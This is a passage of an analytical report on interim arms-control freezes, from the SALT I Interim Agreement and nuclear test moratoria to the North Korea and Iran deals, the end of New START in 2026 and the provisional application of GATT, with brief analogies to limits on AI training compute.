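Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate alone and the Interim Agreement to both houses, for approval by a joint resolution. The State Department justified this by saying that the agreement was limited in scope and time and would last only until the parties had negotiated a treaty. Thomas Morgan, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, the predecessor of section 303(b), as the legal reason (Congressional Record, 1972). Claude Pepper, a Florida Democrat, thought the House should have voted on the ABM Treaty as well, because it was so important to the country's security.

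The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved both agreements unanimously in July, as NZPA-Reuter's *Changes in Pact Text* reported. The full Senate consented to the ABM Treaty on 3 August, 88 to 2. The Interim Agreement took longer. The House passed the joint resolution on the Interim Agreement on 18 August, 330 to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. The House committee had removed the preamble from the administration's draft, hoping that both houses could then pass the same text before the recess, but the Senate added an amendment of its own. The House accepted the Senate's version on 25 September, 308 to 4, as Voteview records, and Nixon signed it on 30 September as Public Law 92-448.

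In 1972 the joint resolution was unexpectedly slower than the two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate consented to the permanent ABM Treaty 69 days after signature, while the resolution approving the five-year Interim Agreement took 127 days to pass both houses and reach Nixon. The resolution had to pass a second chamber, and senators could attach their views to it more easily than to a treaty they had to accept or reject. Because neither agreement could enter into force without the other, the slower vote also delayed the ABM Treaty. The delay did little harm because the standstill was already in place.

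In *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement* (1972), Nixon called the process a "cooperative venture". He had wanted Congress to decide for itself that the agreements served the country's interests. Congressional approval gave him political cover as well as legal authority, because members of both parties had voted for the unequal limits.

### Senator Jackson's objection

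Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State and one of the best-informed members of Congress on nuclear weapons, objected to the agreement because it let the Soviet Union keep about 650 more missile launchers than the United States. Administration officials replied that the American lead in multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and technology in general protected the country well. A *Baltimore Sun* editorial that the Senate majority leader put into the Congressional Record on 11 August quotes Jackson's answer, "You cannot freeze technology". He expected the Soviet Union to catch up in technology while a permanent treaty kept the United States behind in numbers.

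This argument was stronger than a complaint about unequal numbers, because the American advantages were temporary and the limits did not preserve them. The Soviet Union first tested missiles with independently targeted warheads in August 1973, ten months after the agreement entered into force, and it had more launchers and larger missiles to carry them.

Jackson had also proposed that the United States abandon the agreement if the Soviet Union carried out a huge weapons build-up. According to the editorial, he dropped that idea, and the administration then backed his demand for equal numbers in the next treaty. The dispute delayed the Senate for weeks. In a briefing preserved at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Hugh Scott, the Senate Republican leader, reported that disagreement over Jackson's amendment was still preventing a deal on debate time. On 14 September the Senate adopted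 the amendment by 56 votes to 35, according to Voteview.

According to NTI, the amendment asked the president to ensure that any later treaty set American ceilings on intercontinental forces no lower than the Soviet ones. It left the Interim Agreement unchanged and did not bind the president. Elsewhere in the resolution, U.S. Congress (1972) endorsed a declaration that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow, including its reference to the security interests of both countries "based on the principle of equality".

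The amendment was only a request, but it had considerable influence because any later treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and 56 senators had just said what they wanted in one. In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, and SALT II used the same figure. Jackson still opposed SALT II, partly because it let the Soviet Union keep its 308 launchers for modern heavy missiles and did not allow the United States to build any.

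### What the freeze left out

The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many as the Soviet Union. It also left out American aircraft based in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and the missile submarines of Britain and France. The Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov stated that if America's allies added submarines beyond those they had or were building, the Soviet Union could add a corresponding number. The United States rejected this claim twice before signing.

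The Interim Agreement's most important omission was a limit on the number of warheads on each missile. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) releases several warheads that can hit different targets, and the United States had begun deploying such missiles in 1970. *Special SALT BriefNotes*, briefing notes from May 1972 that survive in an online copy of uncertain origin, state that the United States "had no ongoing program but MIRV" and blame the Soviet side for rejecting American proposals to limit MIRV tests and deployment. But each government had proposed limits that suited it. The Americans wanted a test ban with inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviets wanted a production ban that nobody could have verified.

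The State Department told Nixon that the agreement allowed the United States to convert its existing launchers to two new missiles that carried multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). The land-based Minuteman III carried three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon usually carried about ten. By the time the two governments exchanged data for SALT II in June 1979, the United States had 550 Minuteman III launchers and 496 Poseidon launchers. Together they could deliver roughly 6,600 warheads, though the number of American launchers had not increased since 1972. The Soviet Union, which had no MIRVs in 1972, had 752 launchers for missiles that carried them by 1979.

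American estimates at the time put the US total of strategic warheads and bombs at about 5,700 in 1972 and 8,500 in 1977, and the Soviet total at about 2,500 and 4,000. These figures are rough because analysts counted bombs in different ways, but nobody disputes that both arsenals grew by around half or more while the number of launchers stayed level.

Limiting warheads would have required a way to count them. The SALT II negotiators eventually adopted a rule that counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them, so each side could rely on the tests it observed. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), a draft from November of that year, already had an article on MIRV limits and a separate protocol on verifying them. But by then the United States had finished deploying Minuteman III.

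A cap on training compute would leave a similar gap. Developers could improve their models with better algorithms and data, or use the chips they were not allowed to train with to run more copies of existing models.

#### Statements the other side had not accepted

The American delegation tried to close some gaps with statements of its own. The two sides could not agree on a definition of a heavy missile, so on 26 May the delegation announced that it would consider any missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest existing light missile, the Soviet SS-11. The delegation also stated that deploying mobile land-based missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Soviet Union had refused to include these missiles in the agreement, arguing that neither side had any.

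The House Foreign Affairs Committee warned in its report that it would regard actions inconsistent with these statements as grave matters. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union replaced many of its SS-11s with the SS-19, which was considerably larger and carried up to six warheads. Many in Washington felt cheated, but the Soviet Union had not broken the agreement, because its negotiators had openly declined to accept the American definition. The American statement had let the delegation sign on time and defend the text at home, but it did not limit Soviet missiles.

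### Limits without an agreement, 1977 to 1986

The SALT II talks began in November 1972 but had not produced a treaty when the Interim Agreement was due to expire on 3 October 1977. On 23 September the United States announced that it would continue to honour the agreement while the talks went on, provided that the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union made a similar announcement on 25 September, according to NTI.

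The agreement lapsed on schedule, and these statements replaced its legal obligations with two declarations of policy, each conditional on the other side's behaviour. Neither side now had to give six months' notice before withdrawing. The statements also spared President Carter another vote in Congress on unequal limits, which he might well have lost by then. The arrangement had no end date and lasted almost 21 months, until Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979.

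After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, and the treaty never entered into force. According to the reference page *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and later Ronald Reagan agreed to comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, and his secretary of state had declared it dead, but in May 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut the existing agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

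The limits the two governments observed differed slightly from those in the treaty. The Soviet Union had declared 2,504 launchers and bombers when it signed, and because the treaty was not in force, it did not reduce them to the treaty's limit of 2,400. The American government held that the Soviet Union should at least not exceed 2,504. Mutual restraint preserved the ceilings each side already met but not the reductions, which would have been the main Soviet concession.

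The restraint did require the United States to give up weapons when it approached a ceiling. In June 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle the launchers on an older Poseidon submarine because a new Trident submarine was about to take the country over the SALT II limit on missiles with MIRVs. The treaty would have expired at the end of that year even if both countries had ratified it.

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on the SALT limits. His administration accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type of ICBM where the treaty allowed one, and of encoding the data from its missile tests. The Soviet Union denied any violation. On 28 November the US Air Force deployed its 131st bomber with long-range cruise missiles, which put the country over the combined limit of 1,320 for such bombers and missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet government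 replied that it would observe the limits for the time being.

Fourteen years passed between the signing in Moscow and Reagan's announcement, but a binding agreement on offensive missiles was in force for only five of them. For the rest of the time, the two governments relied on an understanding between delegations, parallel statements and an unratified treaty. This is fairly strong evidence that states can keep to a ceiling without a legal obligation when both are content with it. It is weaker evidence that they would keep to a ceiling one of them badly wants to exceed. American planners had no programme for more launchers in the 1970s, and when the United States wanted more cruise-missile bombers in 1986, Reagan removed the limit with an announcement.

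### Holding a line, or locking in inequality

The agreement's supporters in 1972 mostly compared it with what they expected to happen without it. William Mailliard, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without it the Soviet Union would probably have had more than 2,000 launchers by mid-1977, against just over 1,000 American ones. The physicist Edward Teller had told the committee that matching the Soviet build-up would cost about $2 billion a year. An overview printed with one edition of the *Interim Agreement* calls it "a holding action", meant to allow time for further negotiations.

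By that standard the agreement succeeded. In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers and 950 launchers on submarines, ten fewer than the 2,358 that the agreement implied. It had scrapped more than 200 old launchers to get there. Nobody outside Moscow knew, however, whether it would have gone on to 2,000 ICBMs without the agreement. Soviet planners may have intended to stop near the agreed levels anyway and turn to better missiles, as the Americans had done a few years earlier. The freeze gave Washington certainty about the number of Soviet launchers and may also have held that number down.

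The charge that the Interim Agreement locked in inequality is only partly right. The United States already had fewer launchers, because it had stopped adding them in the 1960s and the Soviet Union had not. A freeze favours whichever side is ahead when it starts, but the United States had no plans to catch up. SALT II set equal overall ceilings but kept the Soviet monopoly on modern heavy missiles, despite Article VII and Jackson's amendment, so Jackson had reason to worry that temporary concessions would become permanent.

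Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine made a different criticism on 3 August 1972, in the debate on the ABM Treaty. According to the Congressional Record, he said that arms control agreements had too often "simply accelerated the arms race in areas not covered by the formal agreement", and pointed out that the Senate had just passed a military budget that continued the build-up of offensive weapons. He thought the case for MIRVs had mostly disappeared, because they had been designed largely to get through missile defences, which the treaty was about to restrict to a few sites.

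The growth in warheads does not prove Muskie's point, because the United States had been deploying MIRVs for two years before it signed. The Pentagon's next steps are better evidence. That summer a spokesman said that because the SALT agreements ruled out superiority in numbers of missiles, the department was recommending "technological superiority", including new warheads that could destroy missile silos. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, also asked Congress for money to begin work on a long-range cruise missile for submarines, a weapon the agreement did not restrict. At least some of the effort that the freeze blocked did go elsewhere, and military leaders' support for the agreement depended in part on this being allowed.

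The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022) presents the freeze as a prelude to SALT II, which was meant to bring reductions. But the first treaty to cut deployed strategic warheads was START I, which the two countries signed in 1991 and which entered into force in 1994, 22 years after the Interim Agreement. By then each side had several thousand more warheads than in 1972.

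## Freezes held by matching statements or short deals

When the SALT I limits on missile launchers expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union each announced that it would keep to them as long as the other did. Governments have frozen nuclear tests in the same way. They have also used short written deals, which no legislature approved, to freeze North Korean reactors and Iranian centrifuges. Such a freeze can begin within days or weeks, but how well it holds depends on five choices:

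- The governments choose a baseline, the level or activity at which everybody stops. It can be zero, a number, or whatever each side has on a given date.
- They settle what each side gives. Both may accept the same restraint, or one may stop an activity in return for fuel, money or relief from sanctions.
- They decide who checks. This may be international inspectors, or only each government's own satellites and seismometers.
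- They set an end date or leave the freeze open.
- They make it easy or hard to undo. A notice period helps, but the physical work matters as much. A government that may legally leave overnight can still need years to build what the freeze stopped, unless it has prepared in secret.

### No nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. Both were about to begin large test series and went ahead with them. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, the day negotiations on a permanent ban were to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union also stopped. Britain made the same offer. The baseline was simple because all three countries were to stop testing entirely.

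The ten weeks' warning led to a rush of testing. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October. The Soviet Union, which had meanwhile abandoned its own halt, carried out two more on 1 and 3 November, after the starting date. Eisenhower announced that this released the United States from its commitment, but that it would hold off anyway. None of the three countries then tested for 34 months.

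The governments had no agreed way to check compliance. That summer, experts from both blocs had designed a network of up to 170 land stations and ten ships, but it was never built because the governments could not agree on who would run it or how often foreigners could inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Western governments wanted up to twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which offered three. So each side relied on its own seismometers and air-sampling aircraft, which were very unlikely to miss a large explosion in the atmosphere but could miss a small one underground. What counted as a test was also open to interpretation. In 1960 and 1961, scientists at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos ran a few dozen experiments in which a chain reaction released less energy than a pound of explosive, and the US government did not count these as tests.

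Eisenhower extended his one-year promise to the end of 1959. He then announced that the United States considered itself free to test again but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised that his country would not test unless the West did. The moratorium rested on these two promises for its last twenty months. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

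On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it began on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of roughly 50 megatons. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July to prepare, while the Geneva talks were still going on. The United States resumed testing within two weeks, but only with small underground explosions, and it did not begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962. In March 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

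Inspectors looking into suspicious tremors would not have helped him much, though. American instruments detected the Soviet tests at once but could not detect the preparations, which the inspection plans did not cover either. A freeze on AI training runs would have the same weakness, because a developer could prepare its next run while complying.

The United States, Russia and China have not openly tested nuclear weapons since the 1990s, and this halt too rests on national statements, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. Disputes over small explosions remain hard to settle. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the top American arms control diplomat, accused China of secret tests, including preparations for explosions of hundreds of tons. China's ambassador rejected this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks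 needed* (2026). President Trump had already told the Pentagon in October 2025 to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. President Putin replied that Russia would have to reciprocate if the United States tested, as CBS News reported in *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026).

### The 150-kiloton limit, 1976 to 1990

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was to start on 31 March 1976, and the United States fired several much larger devices in the months before. The Senate had still not voted on the treaty by then, so each government announced that year that it would observe the limit anyway.

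Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, and the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. But neither could easily tell a slight breach from a large one. The treaty's exchange of geological data was to begin only after ratification, so each side had to estimate the other's yields from distant seismometers. Seismologists use a formula of the form

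m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude of the tremor, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that depend partly on the rock. The value of b is about 0.75. The hard rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves so well that a is roughly 0.35 higher there than in Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada value for a Soviet test would therefore overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or almost three. A permitted test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440.

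From 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists thought the government had not corrected enough for the difference in rock, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. That summer American scientists measured a Soviet explosion from a hole drilled close to it, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, the Senate consented 98 to 0, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

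Two announcements had kept the limit in place for more than fourteen years, through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the collapse of SALT II and six years of accusations. The most likely reason is that neither side badly needed larger tests. Both were putting several smaller warheads on each missile, and they could develop those without exceeding the limit.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 to 2002

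In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and the United States considered bombing the site. Instead, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October, a short document that the Clinton administration regarded as a political commitment and did not submit to the Senate.

North Korea shut down its reactor and its plutonium extraction plant, stopped work on two much larger reactors, and left the fuel rods in storage. In return, the United States agreed to arrange two new reactors, of a type less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003, and to provide 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stayed at Yongbyon throughout.

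North Korea met most of its obligations at the start, while the American obligations stretched over a decade and depended on money from Congress, South Korea and Japan. Oil shipments often came late. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002.

The baseline was a list of buildings, all part of the plutonium route to a bomb. The framework addressed the other route, uranium enrichment, only indirectly, by referring to a 1992 declaration by the two Koreas. In October 2002 American officials told North Korea they knew of a secret enrichment programme. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

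North Korea could undo some of the freeze much faster than the rest. The fuel rods had never left Yongbyon, so the country could begin extracting their plutonium within months, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. But it never finished the two larger reactors, which American officials had expected to produce enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. They had decayed during eight years without work. The freeze did lasting good mainly by stopping construction long enough to ruin these reactors.

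### The Joint Plan of Action with Iran, 2014 to 2016

Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed on the Joint Plan of Action in Geneva on 24 November 2013. It took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months, renewable by mutual consent, while they negotiated a full agreement. Its commitments were formally voluntary. President Obama could carry out the American part without a vote because Congress had let him waive the sanctions concerned.

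Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and bombs use about 90 percent. Most of the work lies at the lower end, so a stock enriched to 20 percent is already most of the way to bomb material. Iran had 209 kilograms of such uranium, in the gas form that centrifuges use. Under the plan it undertook to:

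- enrich no uranium above 5 percent;
- dilute half of its 20 percent gas and convert the rest into an oxide, which is harder to enrich further;
- leave idle the centrifuges that were not already enriching, about half of the 19,000 it had installed;
- end the six months with no more gas enriched to 5 percent than it had at the start;
- put no fuel into the unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium.

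In return, Iran received eight instalments totalling $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, which foreign banks had been holding because of sanctions. The other governments also suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and car manufacturing, but kept the main ones on oil and banking. The American government valued the package at $6 billion to $7 billion.

IAEA inspectors visited the enrichment plants daily, and the agency reported every month. Two of the eight payments fell due only after inspectors confirmed progress on dilution. By July 2014 the agency could report that Iran had diluted or converted all its 20 percent gas. The agency also caught small problems early. In November 2014, for example, it reported that Iran had fed gas into a newer type of centrifuge, and Iran stopped after American officials objected.

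The negotiators missed their first deadline and extended the plan to 24 November 2014, then to 30 June 2015, and then by a few days at a time until they reached the full deal on 14 July. The interim limits stayed in place until that deal took effect on 16 January 2016, so the six-month plan ran for almost two years. With each long extension, Iran received more instalments, at about $700 million a month, and accepted further steps, such as turning part of its 20 percent oxide into reactor fuel.

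Short terms limited what either side could lose. Iran could have restarted its idle centrifuges within weeks but would have needed months to replace the uranium gas enriched to 20 percent. The United States could have reimposed sanctions in a day and would have lost only the money already paid.

### The end of START I, December 2009

START I expired on 5 December 2009, fifteen years after it entered into force. The parties could have extended it for five years, but neither wanted to. Russia especially disliked having American inspectors at the gates of its missile factory in Votkinsk, where they had counted departing missiles since 1988.

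The replacement treaty was not ready, and American negotiators had tried and failed to arrange a temporary agreement that would keep some verification going. On 4 December Presidents Obama and Medvedev issued a joint statement that their countries would "continue to work together in the spirit of the START Treaty" and intended to bring a new treaty into force as soon as possible. The statement contained no numbers, although it is often described as keeping the limits, and a government could have read almost anything into "spirit".

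Inspections stopped the same weekend, and the team at Votkinsk went home. The presidents could not have continued inspections by statement alone, because the inspectors' legal immunity came from START I and the American government could not easily replace it without a law. Senator Richard Lugar had introduced a bill to protect Russian inspectors if Russia did the same for Americans, but Congress did not pass it. A numerical limit needs no such legal protection, because a government can observe it by not building more weapons.

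The fourteen-month gap between START I's expiry and New START's entry into force did little visible harm. START I allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers, and by its counting rules the United States had 1,188 in July 2009 and Russia had 809. Neither side had any reason to rush to build weapons it was about to agree to scrap. A 2002 treaty on deployed warheads also remained in force, though it had no inspections of its own and its limit did not apply until the end of 2012.

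### The end of New START, February 2026

New START allowed one extension, which Presidents Biden and Putin used in 2021, so it had to end on 5 February 2026. For its last three years, it was already a freeze held by matching statements. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty but announced that it would keep to the central limits until the expiry date, and the United States made a matching announcement, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026). A month later Russia stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces, as Isachenkov reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (2023).

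#### Russia's offer

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's central limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads, for one year after the treaty expired, if the United States acted "in a similar spirit" and avoided steps that would upset the balance of deterrence (Kremlin, *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council*, 2025). After that year Russia would decide whether to continue. He did not mention inspections or data exchanges. He said that American missile defences, including planned interceptors in space, could nullify the effort. Since the United States was already working on such defences, Russia would have had a ready excuse to leave.

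*Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, advised American officials to ask why Putin was making the offer now and to settle their own priorities before answering. The main objection in Washington was that the limits did not cover China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads.

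Trump told reporters in October 2025 that Putin's proposal sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Two days before the treaty expired, Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, said, "The lack of an answer is also an answer" (Japan Today, *Russia is ready for new world with no nuclear arms limits*). The Foreign Ministry then declared that the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations or symmetrical declarations", so the 2023 statements no longer applied either.

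#### A reported handshake

On the day New START expired, Axios reported (*U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration*, 2026) that Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had negotiated with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi, on the sidelines of talks about Ukraine. One source said both sides would observe the treaty's terms for at least six months while they discussed a new one. An American official said the deal would have to be a "handshake" because the law did not permit an extension. Other sources cautioned that both presidents still had to approve it. The State Department's arms control officials had taken no active part in the negotiations.

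Neither president publicly endorsed the plan. Trump posted that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending a bad one, and his press secretary knew of no deal. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed an understanding that both sides would act responsibly and begin talks soon, but said he could hardly imagine an informal extension. Perhaps the envoys agreed on something their presidents never adopted. By October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reported that the two countries had no treaties limiting their arsenals, no unofficial understandings and no negotiations.

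Russia's position changed within a week, at least in tone. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Duma that the moratorium announced by Putin remained in effect as long as the United States stayed within the limits. The next day his spokeswoman said the ministry's earlier statement still stood, according to TASS (2026). The two statements are compatible if Lavrov was describing a policy and the ministry was denying an obligation.

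#### Numbers without definitions

Höller (2026), in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*, pointed out that without inspections each government must judge the other's compliance from its own intelligence. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast by two arms control specialists, also noted that Putin's offer kept the treaty's numbers but dropped its definitions, so each government could decide for itself what counted as a deployed strategic weapon. Lewis gave Russia's Oreshnik missile as an example, because he thinks Putin treats it as intercontinental or intermediate-range depending on which suits him.

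The US could also expand its forces without much construction. To comply with New START, the Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, a change Lewis believes it can fairly easily reverse. Reopening the tubes would add 56 launchers. Crews could also load more warheads on existing missiles while a submarine is in port, without Russia seeing.

In July 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, claimed that the United States had confirmed it was ready to use this reserve capacity and to convert some aircraft back to nuclear missions, though it was not yet talking of more warheads (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*, on a Russian state news site). In August, after the reported six-month handshake deal had expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in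 Washington, as saying there was no information that the United States had exceeded the limits. The limits may have held mostly because reloading missiles takes months, so this is weak evidence of restraint.

Guterres (2026) said in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that, for the first time in more than half a century, there were no binding limits on the two countries' strategic arsenals. That is true only if the ABM Treaty on missile defences counts as such a limit. Lewis counts it, but he reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, corrects him by pointing to the long gap after the SALT I agreement lapsed.

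### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders in this format. They adopted a "Declaration towards Peace", and each government published its own version, with the countries listed in a different order (Ozimek 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The leaders repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

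The declaration set no deadline or format for talks and committed no one to a new treaty, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. It was also not a freeze, since none of the three governments promised to stop at any level. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or among the three, Kommersant reported in *Рябков* (2026). Trump also announced that he and Xi would agree on guardrails for AI.

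Kimball called the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient" in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in 2022 and had held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. He proposed that the five countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and add no warheads to their existing missiles.

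As under SALT I, satellites could count the missiles but not the warheads inside them. A freeze at present levels would also restrict China most, and China is the least willing to accept one. It would have to stay at a little over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have several thousand. The Pentagon expects China to reach 1,000 by 2030, and Chinese diplomats refuse to join disarmament negotiations because their arsenal is so much smaller.

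### The freezes compared

| Freeze | Written or not | Inspected or not | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Separate public statements | No | November 1958 to September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing two days after announcing it |
| 150-kiloton limit | Signed treaty, observed through separate statements before ratification | Not routinely; one joint experiment in 1988 | March 1976 to December 1990 | The treaty entered into force |
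| Agreed Framework | Signed political commitment | Yes, at the listed sites | October 1994 to December 2002 | It collapsed over uranium enrichment |
| Joint Plan of Action | Agreed text of voluntary measures | Yes, daily at the enrichment plants | January 2014 to January 2016 | A fuller deal replaced it |
| After START I | One joint statement, without numbers | No | December 2009 to February 2011 | New START entered into force |
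| Suspended New START | Separate statements | No | February 2023 to February 2026 | The treaty expired |
| After New START | Russian statements and a reported handshake | No | From February 2026 | No agreed end, and no talks by December 2026 |

A signed text did not make a freeze last. The limit on test yields rested on two announcements and lasted longer than any of the others, while the Agreed Framework, which had signatures and resident inspectors, collapsed within three months of the first accusation. Inspectors mattered most where the two sides exchanged different things. When both sides accept the same limit, each can respond to a breach by exceeding the limit too. The United States could respond to North Korean plutonium production only by stopping oil shipments, not by making plutonium itself, so it had to know what was happening at Yongbyon.

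In all three freezes that ended in a stronger limit, the governments had signed a treaty or were actively negotiating one. The test moratorium is the exception, because the Soviet Union resumed testing while negotiators were still meeting in Geneva. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a freeze helps bring about a treaty or lasts because a treaty is already on the way.

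## Whether an interim arrangement helps or hinders the full treaty

Longer arrangements outside arms control are a better test of whether acting early makes a full treaty more likely, because the few freezes that ended in a stronger limit cannot settle the question. Governments applied the world's main trade rules provisionally for 47 years. The EU and Canada have applied most of their trade agreement provisionally since 2017. The United States and Cuba have observed a maritime boundary since 1978 under a treaty on which the Senate has never voted.

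### The case for starting early

Besides building trust, early application can create an incentive to ratify, as Juan Manuel Gómez-Robledo noted in his *First report on the provisional application of treaties* (2013) for the International Law Commission.

An interim arrangement could make ratification more likely in several ways. Officials write regulations, train staff and begin reporting, so by the time of the vote the country has already done much of the work of complying. Legislators can judge the treaty by its results instead of by forecasts, as the Duma could after years of Open Skies test flights. Once a committee or secretariat has started work, the people in it want the treaty to survive. Refusal also becomes harder, because a vote against the treaty takes away something that people already have. An exporter who has sold abroad for two years without paying a tariff will probably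 lobby harder to keep that advantage than he would have to get it.

This last effect depends on the refusal actually ending early application. If nothing happens after a legislature votes no, refusing costs nothing.

### The case for waiting

Early application can also remove the reason to ratify. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 points to a government, and the political trouble of getting it through parliament takes away 3. Without early application, ratifying leaves the government 7 points better off. If early application already gives it nine-tenths of the treaty's benefits, ratifying adds only 1 point and still takes away 3, so a sensible government would not bring the bill forward. The incentive returns only if everyone believes that early application will stop unless the government ratifies.

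Legislators may also object to provisional application on principle, and a legislature that feels bypassed can oppose the treaty itself. Gómez-Robledo reports the charge that provisional application can be a "subterfuge" for evading legislators. In a 2012 statement published by the United Nations, Australia said that early application "does not sit comfortably" with its practice of sending treaties to parliament before ratification.

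### GATT, 1948 to 1995

In October 1947, 23 countries finished negotiating a set of tariff cuts and trade rules, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). They expected that a larger treaty would soon create an International Trade Organization to administer the rules. They did not want to wait for it because the American president's authority to cut tariffs was due to expire in mid-1948. Eight governments, including the United States and Britain, signed a Protocol of Provisional Application and began applying the agreement on 1 January 1948. The others soon followed.

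In March 1948, 53 countries signed the larger treaty in Havana. President Truman sent it to Congress in 1949, but neither house voted on it, and in December 1950 his administration announced that it would not try again. Most other governments had been waiting for the United States, and the organisation was never set up.

This fits the case for waiting, since American exporters already had their tariff cuts and Congress could ignore the Havana treaty without losing them. But the treaty also faced other obstacles. Protectionists thought it went too far, many business groups thought it gave governments too many exceptions, and by late 1950 Washington was preoccupied with the Korean War.

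Congress resented GATT as well. Truman had joined it under a statute that let him negotiate tariffs, without asking Congress to vote on the agreement. From 1951 Congress stated in successive trade acts that they implied neither approval nor disapproval of GATT. In 1955 GATT's members drafted a plan for a modest organisation to administer the agreement, but Congress did not approve it. Congress did not openly authorise payment of the American share of GATT's running costs until 1974, and then only with another disclaimer.

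The protocol also had a limitation clause, which required governments to apply many of the rules, including those on quotas and subsidies, only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". An American statute older than GATT allowed extra duties on subsidised imports without the proof of harm to domestic producers that GATT required. The United States relied on the clause to keep this practice until 1979. Almost no government accepted GATT definitively, partly because doing so would have meant changing such laws or negotiating an exception.

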